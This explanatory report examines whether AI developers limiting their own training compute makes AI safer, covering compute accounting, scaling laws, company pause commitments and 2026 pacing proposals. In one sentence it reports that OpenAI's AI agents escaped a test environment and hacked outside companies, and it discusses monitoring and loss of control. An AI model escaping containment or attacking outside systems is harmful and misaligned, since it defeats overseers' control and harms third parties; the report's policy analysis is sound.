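# Does limiting its own compute make a developer's AI safer?

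## What does it mean for a developer to limit its own compute?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models. It is one of the three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms. The amount used to train the largest models has grown roughly fourfold every year since about 2010. A developer limits its own compute when it chooses to use less compute than it could to build more capable models. It might keep a training run small, pause training, or move machines from research to serving customers.

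In 2026, AI companies began to turn this idea from theory into policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed in August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. A month later the head of its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers across the industry should improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei, 2026).

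Compute attracts this attention partly because outsiders can count it. Anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that chips are physical objects that fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, and that only a few firms can make them. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

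### What companies spend compute on

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data, mostly text. A common rule of thumb gives its cost:

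pretraining FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the text. The 6 comes from counting operations. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four operations more. (Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters in use.)

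For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 50,000 A100s ten weeks at full speed. Real runs are much slower. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, which would lengthen the run to between 29 and 67 weeks. The example is about as large as Anthropic's runs get, with some exceptions. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum comment on figures from the company.

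Those Anthropic figures include reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training, in which the developer sets a model tasks and rewards good results. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave helpfully during this stage. The rule of thumb does not cover RL. In 2024 Heim and Koessler could treat the compute used after pretraining as negligible, since it was usually around 1% of the pretraining compute and rarely above 14%, but that was before companies ran RL on a large scale. Even then, they noted that improvements after pretraining could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

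Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu, who work with the research group Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of it. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. These percentages are shares of spending and have wide error bars. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

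Experiments take so much compute because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will work. Researchers supply the ideas and use compute to test them, according to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). In one model the paper uses, software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If that is right, a company that halved its research compute and kept all its researchers would lose about 27% of its progress.

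The other large expense is inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Research was still the larger expense in the first half of 2026. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's compute bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers.

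Companies also run AI agents on their own work, including building the next model, which blurs the line between using a model and developing one. When an agent rewrites training code, its compute is counted as inference even though it is doing capability research. Companies do a good deal of this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

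Safety work also needs compute. Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate is conservative because it leaves out projects that improve both safety and capability, as well as the classifiers that detect misuse. It is also a poor measure of effort, because safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Monitoring can take much more compute. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. A developer that cut all its compute evenly would therefore cut some of its safeguards too.

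### Kinds of limit

With so many uses for the same machines, "using less compute" can describe very different policies.

- A company can cap a single run, say at 10²⁵ FLOP. By the rule of thumb it must then settle for a smaller model, less data, or both. The cap is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but on OpenAI's 2024 figures it would leave some 90% of research spending untouched. The company also has to decide whether RL counts. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining only, while the European Union's AI Act suggests adding up everything that enhances the model before release.
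- It can cap yearly growth. Compute spending has been rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that held itself to doubling would still have four times as much after two years, but one that kept quadrupling would have sixteen times as much.
- It can pause. OpenAI's two-week stop in 2026 covered RL on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it used the time to strengthen safeguards. A pause is the simplest limit to announce. Its effect depends on what the company does with the idle machines and on what happens on the day it ends.
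- It can set a compute share cap, a ceiling on the fraction of its compute that goes to capability research, and use the rest for customers or safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out such a scheme. A share cap alone does not stop growth, since a fifth of a total that quadruples is itself four times as large a year later.
- It can set the limit on a result and let compute follow. OpenAI's chief scientist made a proposal of this kind in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, would measure progress by pretraining loss, which is a score for how badly a pretrained model predicts unseen data. Developers would promise not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone, in the passage that Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits"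 for training, but*, quotes, is a successor to the present practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A limit on results, such as a loss limit, works differently from the others when methods improve. If researchers find a way to get the same capability from half the compute, a company under a FLOP cap can build a stronger model without breaking its promise, while a company under a loss limit reaches that limit with less compute and has to stop there.

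Each of these counts as a limit only if the company could have done otherwise, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it could. A developer that is waiting for chips is not holding back. Unused machines do not by themselves show restraint either. Dean and Larsen put idle compute in a separate category, which includes spares, downtime and new equipment not yet switched on.

### Who sets the limit, and who else keeps it

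A company that limits its own compute sets the limit, decides which work counts toward it, and can lift it when it likes. A law could take those choices away, but the best-known laws that mention compute only add duties above a threshold. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the system against theft and attack. A 2023 US executive order set reporting duties at 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither forbade larger training runs. Heim and Koessler think this is the right way to use such thresholds, because compute is too crude a proxy for risk to determine by itself what a developer must do. Sastry and colleagues describe a stricter option, physically restricting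 how many chips can work together, which would cap training whatever the company wanted.

It also matters whether a company acts alone. OpenAI's pause was unilateral. Amodei wants leading developers to slow down together, so each company would have to believe that the others were holding back. Limiting compute helps with this because compute can be counted. Pachocki's proposal falls between the two, since each developer would make its own promise but all would use the same measure. Much of what companies have published so far describes their normal operations. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post behind the 6% estimate, that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated.

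### Three meanings of "safer"

People who disagree about compute limits are often talking about different things.

They may mean that this particular model is less able to do harm. A model that cannot find serious flaws in software is not much use to a hacker, whatever its safeguards.

They may instead mean that the model is more reliably under control, meaning that it does what its developers intend, and that they would notice and could stop it if it did not. A poorly controlled model can still do little harm, as when a weak model ignores an instruction and deletes a customer's files. A very capable model could do serious harm while following every instruction, if some of those instructions come from a criminal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) draws a similar distinction between misuse, which depends on the safeguards around a model, and loss of control, which depends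 on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

Or they may mean that the world's total risk falls. That total depends on every other developer's models and on whatever protection the restrained company's own model would have provided.

A developer that limits its own compute can make its model safer while making the world more dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a careful company leads the field and plans a model that could find dangerous flaws in widely used software. It intends to give the model to defenders first, so that they can repair the flaws. Then it caps its training run at a tenth of the planned size, and the model it releases is less able to do harm because it cannot find the flaws. Six months later, a careless rival with no cap and few safeguards releases a model that can find them, and nobody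 has repaired them.

Events might not go this way. If the rival had been years behind, or had followed the leader's example, the same cap would have lowered both kinds of risk. Amodei still recognises the danger, and writes in the September essay that one drawback of not building AI is that it may leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

Control is the meaning least directly connected to compute. Using fewer chips does not in itself make a model more obedient or easier to understand. It can help if weaker models are easier to supervise, or if researchers use the delay to develop better methods. Amodei also attaches the second condition, writing that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

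The argument for self-imposed limits has several steps, any of which could be false. First, the developer devotes less compute to building more capable models. Second, its next model is therefore less capable than it would have been, or reaches the same capability later. Third, the weaker model is easier to control, or the delay gives people time to learn how to control the stronger one. Fourth, the risk falls for the developer's own system and, if others do not fill the gap, for everyone else.

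## What have AI companies promised about holding themselves back?

Since 2018, AI companies have promised to hold back under certain conditions. Some promises are rules in a published policy, which the company could abandon only by publicly breaking or rewriting them. Many are only intentions, hedged with "may" or "at some point", and one seems to have been only an impression people took from private conversations. All are voluntary, and hardly any mention compute. Most are about pausing training or delaying a release, which would limit the compute used for more capable models but doesn't set a specific cap.

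### Early promises

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a small nonprofit. It worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case and decide for itself whether a project qualified. The commitment applies only when OpenAI is behind, so if OpenAI led the field, it could keep the commitment without ever slowing down.

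In the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" used for new models. He gave no rate or date, and the limit depended on an agreement that did not exist.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) why a company worried about AI was building it. It argued that some safety problems appear only in large models, so researchers need large models to study them. It acknowledged that building them could speed up the field. It wrote that it generally did not publish its capability research for that reason, and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. It was describing its conduct so far and made no promise about later models.

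Some people nevertheless believed that Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier, meaning not to release models well ahead of everyone else's. In 2024, the company reportedly told someone who asked that it had no such policy, and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead of competing models when it came out.

Anthropic published its first real rule on pausing in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on laboratory safety levels for dangerous germs, and each level had its own safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if a model was going to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in TIME, describes this as a pledge never to train a system unless the company could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures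 were adequate.

In this policy, Anthropic used compute only to trigger safety tests. It had to run the full set whenever "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six and kept the commitment to pause.

The rule was weaker than many readers thought, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had worked out adequate safeguards. But like Anthropic, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements, in its case if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

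### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic used the exit in its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, when it replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safety standards are now among the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy.

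Anthropic's main reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

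A second, practical reason was that the company had found it could not say in advance which tests would show that a future model was dangerous, or which controls would then be enough. It now asks developers for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, instead of listing specific controls as it used to. This is more flexible, but makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its word.

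The main argument is about the world's total risk. It does not rule out that a pause would make Anthropic's own models safer, which was the aim of the old policy. That policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other companies did the same. It is also disputed whether pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, and Anthropic offered little evidence in the new policy that it would.

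Anthropic replaced its old rule with publishing requirements. It must issue a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is continuing. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In April it clarified that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover, which states an intention but does not commit it to pause.

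### What happens when AI speeds up AI research

The most important threshold in the new policy concerns AI that does AI research. Anthropic has redefined it twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, there are two ways to reach it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
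- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the old rate, and automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The old rate here means both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has actually seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses 3 times as much compute as the year before and its methods become 3 times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If the company's researchers only became twice as productive, it would probably fall well short of this, because doubling one input does not usually double progress.

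In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Within days METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the report, argued from that finding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November the company amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

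Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. If the published version of its Risk Report leaves out important information, Anthropic has to let at least one outside reviewer see the report and assess it publicly. It also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical work on its models, test their behaviour systematically, and attempt ambitious new security projects. The policy also has three rules about competitors, two of which can require a delay. In these rules, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold.

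| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay until it can |
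| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

No row requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the case that worries people most. The first row may also rarely apply. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If so, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close.

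If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because other companies' models make its own contribution to the risk look small, the chief executive cannot approve this alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, must also agree.

### Calls to slow down together

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic was asking for a pause but would not pause alone. Its June paper *When AI builds itself*, on how far it had automated its own research, supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand leadership to whoever kept going, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. That week, OpenAI instead argued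 that democratic governments should make the rules, and that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. A week later, on 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked only that the US government back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

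The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said they were not acting alone because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that not calling for an immediate slowdown is a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether the time has come to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording far too soft. He objected to "may need" and to an opening about a "dramatically better future" when many experts see a serious chance of catastrophe.

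The signers were unusually senior. According to Fortune (2026), they included Amodei and several Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Mowshowitz quotes an early count of 546 signers from Anthropic (roughly 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (roughly 3%) and 199 from Google (roughly 2%), with the percentages estimated from LinkedIn. Willison later gave a total of 1,324.

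Employees cannot commit their employers by signing a letter. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, but they endorsed only the building of tools. OpenAI wrote only that AI might one day speed up the development of new models so much that the world would need to slow it down. In November, Pachocki made the more specific proposal of common limits on pretraining loss.

Altman did not commit OpenAI to any limits either. The day after the letter appeared, he told reporters he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. On a podcast, he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself. His remarks about pacing concern what everyone should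 do, though by then the hacking incident had already led OpenAI to pause some of its own training.

### What Amodei offered to do alone

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, contains both kinds of offer. Amodei considers that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

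1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to do this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. This needs the other companies, and some forms of it need government help because they would be legally difficult.
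3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The only step Anthropic took on by itself therefore does not slow anything down. Evaluators inside the company could check whether it was keeping a promise to slow down, which would matter a good deal to rivals deciding whether to slow down too. But in September there was no such promise, and Amodei said explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

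Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business xAI, responded favourably. Karpf objected that the companies should not be setting the pace at all, least of all the one that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Amodei promised in his second essay, on 30 November, that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This is a deployment lag, a rule that only models above a certain age may be used for AI research. It is meant to keep Anthropic from using a new model immediately to develop its successor. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

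Anthropic's 14-day rule is unilateral and easy to understand, but modest. Amodei recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the company's shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors. During the two weeks, Anthropic can continue the same research with its older models and all its compute. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

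In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) estimates how much delay the rule might achieve. If six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, the rule adds 6 × 14 = 84 days. Assuming no progress during the waits favors the rule, but the calculation also assumes that the waits never get longer. Even 90-day waits would add only 540 days on the same assumptions. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

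### The case against Anthropic

The most prominent criticism of Anthropic's record came on 18 November, between its threshold announcement and the second essay, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

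Amodei's second essay, twelve days later, contains the company's fullest defence of its strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that Anthropic shows careful practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. For example, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies often then become interested in the practice. He also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead at many points, and he concedes that a company at the front "also accelerates the field".

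That concession covers much of what the critics say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, but argues that the company's example also draws them into the race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Mowshowitz thinks the practices are not nearly good enough to make up for this.

As critics say, the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to stop when its safeguards fall behind, but the company may still choose to. No rule required the six-week delay in pretraining, and Anthropic says that no security incident prompted it. The old rule lasted only until the company decided that competition had made it unwise. The February change mainly removed a standard that outsiders could have used to say that Anthropic should be pausing and was not.

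### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have promised less about pausing, and most of their promises are older. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including Google, Meta and xAI agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic signed too. Each company chooses its own thresholds, which weakens an otherwise strong promise.

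The safety frameworks that followed make different commitments about halting development. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that if a model became dangerous before protections were ready, it would pause development or release, or take other precautions. In 2025 it added that its response might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures, and Anthropic reached much the same position a year later. Meta's 2025 framework more plainly committed the company to stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack if the company could not reduce the risk. xAI's 2025 framework set targets for tests of its models but had no comparable rule for stopping training.

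Since then, support for slowing down has come from individuals at these companies. A number of Google and Meta employees signed the July letter, but Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both welcomed Amodei's September essay. Neither response committed a company to anything.

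All three companies joined President Trump's accord on "super intelligence" at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Such audits could make a later promise to slow down easier to verify. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) presents the accord as encouraging companies to move fast, summing up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

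## Does less compute mean a less capable model?

If nothing else changes, a model trained with less compute will be less capable. Since 2020 researchers have had formulas that predict part of the difference. In practice, though, developers keep finding methods that get the same capability from less compute, and in 2026 Anthropic built some of its strongest models with smaller training runs than outsiders had assumed. Cutting compute therefore mostly delays a capability. How long depends on how fast methods improve, and on whether the company also cuts the compute it uses to find better ones.

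### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that the loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data or compute increased, dropping about 11% with every tenfold increase in compute. A company could now train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying for it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) says this let companies invest huge sums with some confidence about what they would get.

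The 2020 paper also advised developers to make their models about 5.5 times larger for every tenfold increase in compute, but to use only 1.8 times as much data. That advice turned out to be wrong. After training more than 400 models at DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With about the same compute, it outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters.

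Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters. The constant α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
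- B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data, and β sets how quickly that shrinks.

The researchers found the five constants by fitting the formula to their models, which gave 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues rebuilt the data from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. They estimated α at 0.35, β at 0.37, E at 1.82, A at 482 and B at 2,085.

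### What a tenfold cut does

A developer can reduce only the last two terms of the formula, which together make up the reducible loss. Since pretraining compute C is about 6 × N × D, the developer has to choose between more parameters and more data. At the best split, N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). If we put these into the formula, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). A tenfold cut in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by

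10^(αβ/(α+β))

With the 2022 constants, the exponent is 0.154 and the loss rises by a factor of 1.42. The 2024 constants give an exponent of 0.178 and a factor of 1.51.

That sounds like a lot, but most of the loss is irreducible. Take a run of 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the 400-billion-parameter example above. With the 2024 constants and the best split, its reducible loss would be about 0.063. After a tenfold cut it would be 0.095. The total loss would rise from 1.88 to 1.91, or less than 2%. (These figures extend the curve far beyond the models in the original study, so they are only a rough guide.)

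It is hard to say which abilities the smaller model would lack. Loss is an average over all the words in a large body of text, and a skill such as finding a flaw in a program may affect only a tiny share of them. Caputo notes that the links between scale, benchmarks and real-world use are inexact, and that models sometimes show abilities nobody predicted from their training.

Test scores add another complication. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that

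score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose the slope is 1 and a model loses one unit of capability. If it started one unit above the difficulty of the test, its score drops from 73% to 50%. If it started five units above, its score drops only from 99% to 98%. The same cut in compute could therefore ruin a model's performance on hard tasks and leave easy ones almost untouched. For safety this may be useful, since the abilities that worry people most tend to be at the hard end. But it also means that a developer can't read off from a compute figure whether a particular dangerous ability is within reach.

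Reinforcement learning weakens the link further, because it can greatly improve a model without any change in pretraining loss.

### Better methods make up for missing compute

The scaling formula describes one set of methods. A better network design, cleaner data or a better training procedure shifts the whole curve, so a developer needs less compute for the same capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress by the size of that reduction.

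Estimates of the rate vary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an older figure of about threefold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) suggests about 4.5-fold, on the grounds that RL and better data improve a model's practical skills more than its loss. The newest of these estimates, from Ho and colleagues, is about sixfold. At sixfold a year, such gains would undo a tenfold cut in about 15 months (log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years). At 4.5-fold it would take 18 months, and at threefold 25 months.

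After those 15 months, the restrained company has the model it could have had at the start. It is still behind any rival that made no cut, because that rival has benefited from the same methods. Whether the delay is a long one depends on what people do in that time.

A serious objection to these calculations is that they treat better methods as a multiplier that works equally well at any size, while some evidence suggests that much of the gain appears only at large scale. The main example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM in 2017 and 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer's advantage keeps growing as developers scale up. When researchers compare a large modern model with an old design, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas therefore comes from using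 the same idea at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute. If so, a company that kept its runs small would benefit less from new methods than the sixfold figure implies, and a tenfold cut in compute would delay it by more than 15 months.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, is a well-known case of a stronger model from less pretraining. OpenAI's earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that it used less than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

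GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so OpenAI made about a year's progress in six months while using less pretraining compute. The newsletter attributes this largely to "reasoning" models, which developers train further after pretraining. For a time, this further training gave improvements similar to those from more pretraining, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

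OpenAI was also short of chips and under pressure to release something better, so it chose the approach that needed less compute. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that the company had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the total for three months, when OpenAI also needed chips for customers and experiments. Its choice wasn't an act of restraint, and it doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, insisted at the time that "pre-training isn't dead".

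xAI took the opposite approach with Grok 4, which it pretrained on more data than any earlier model. Ho and colleagues give it 2.51, below GPT-5 and level with o3, an older OpenAI model. A researcher at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn, told the newsletter that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". A large compute budget bought xAI a competitive model, but other companies got as far or further with better methods.

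### How much compute Claude models take

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some had advanced the frontier and some took far less compute than that. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, two Anthropic founders who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, made the disclosure. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many recent improvements came from better algorithms.

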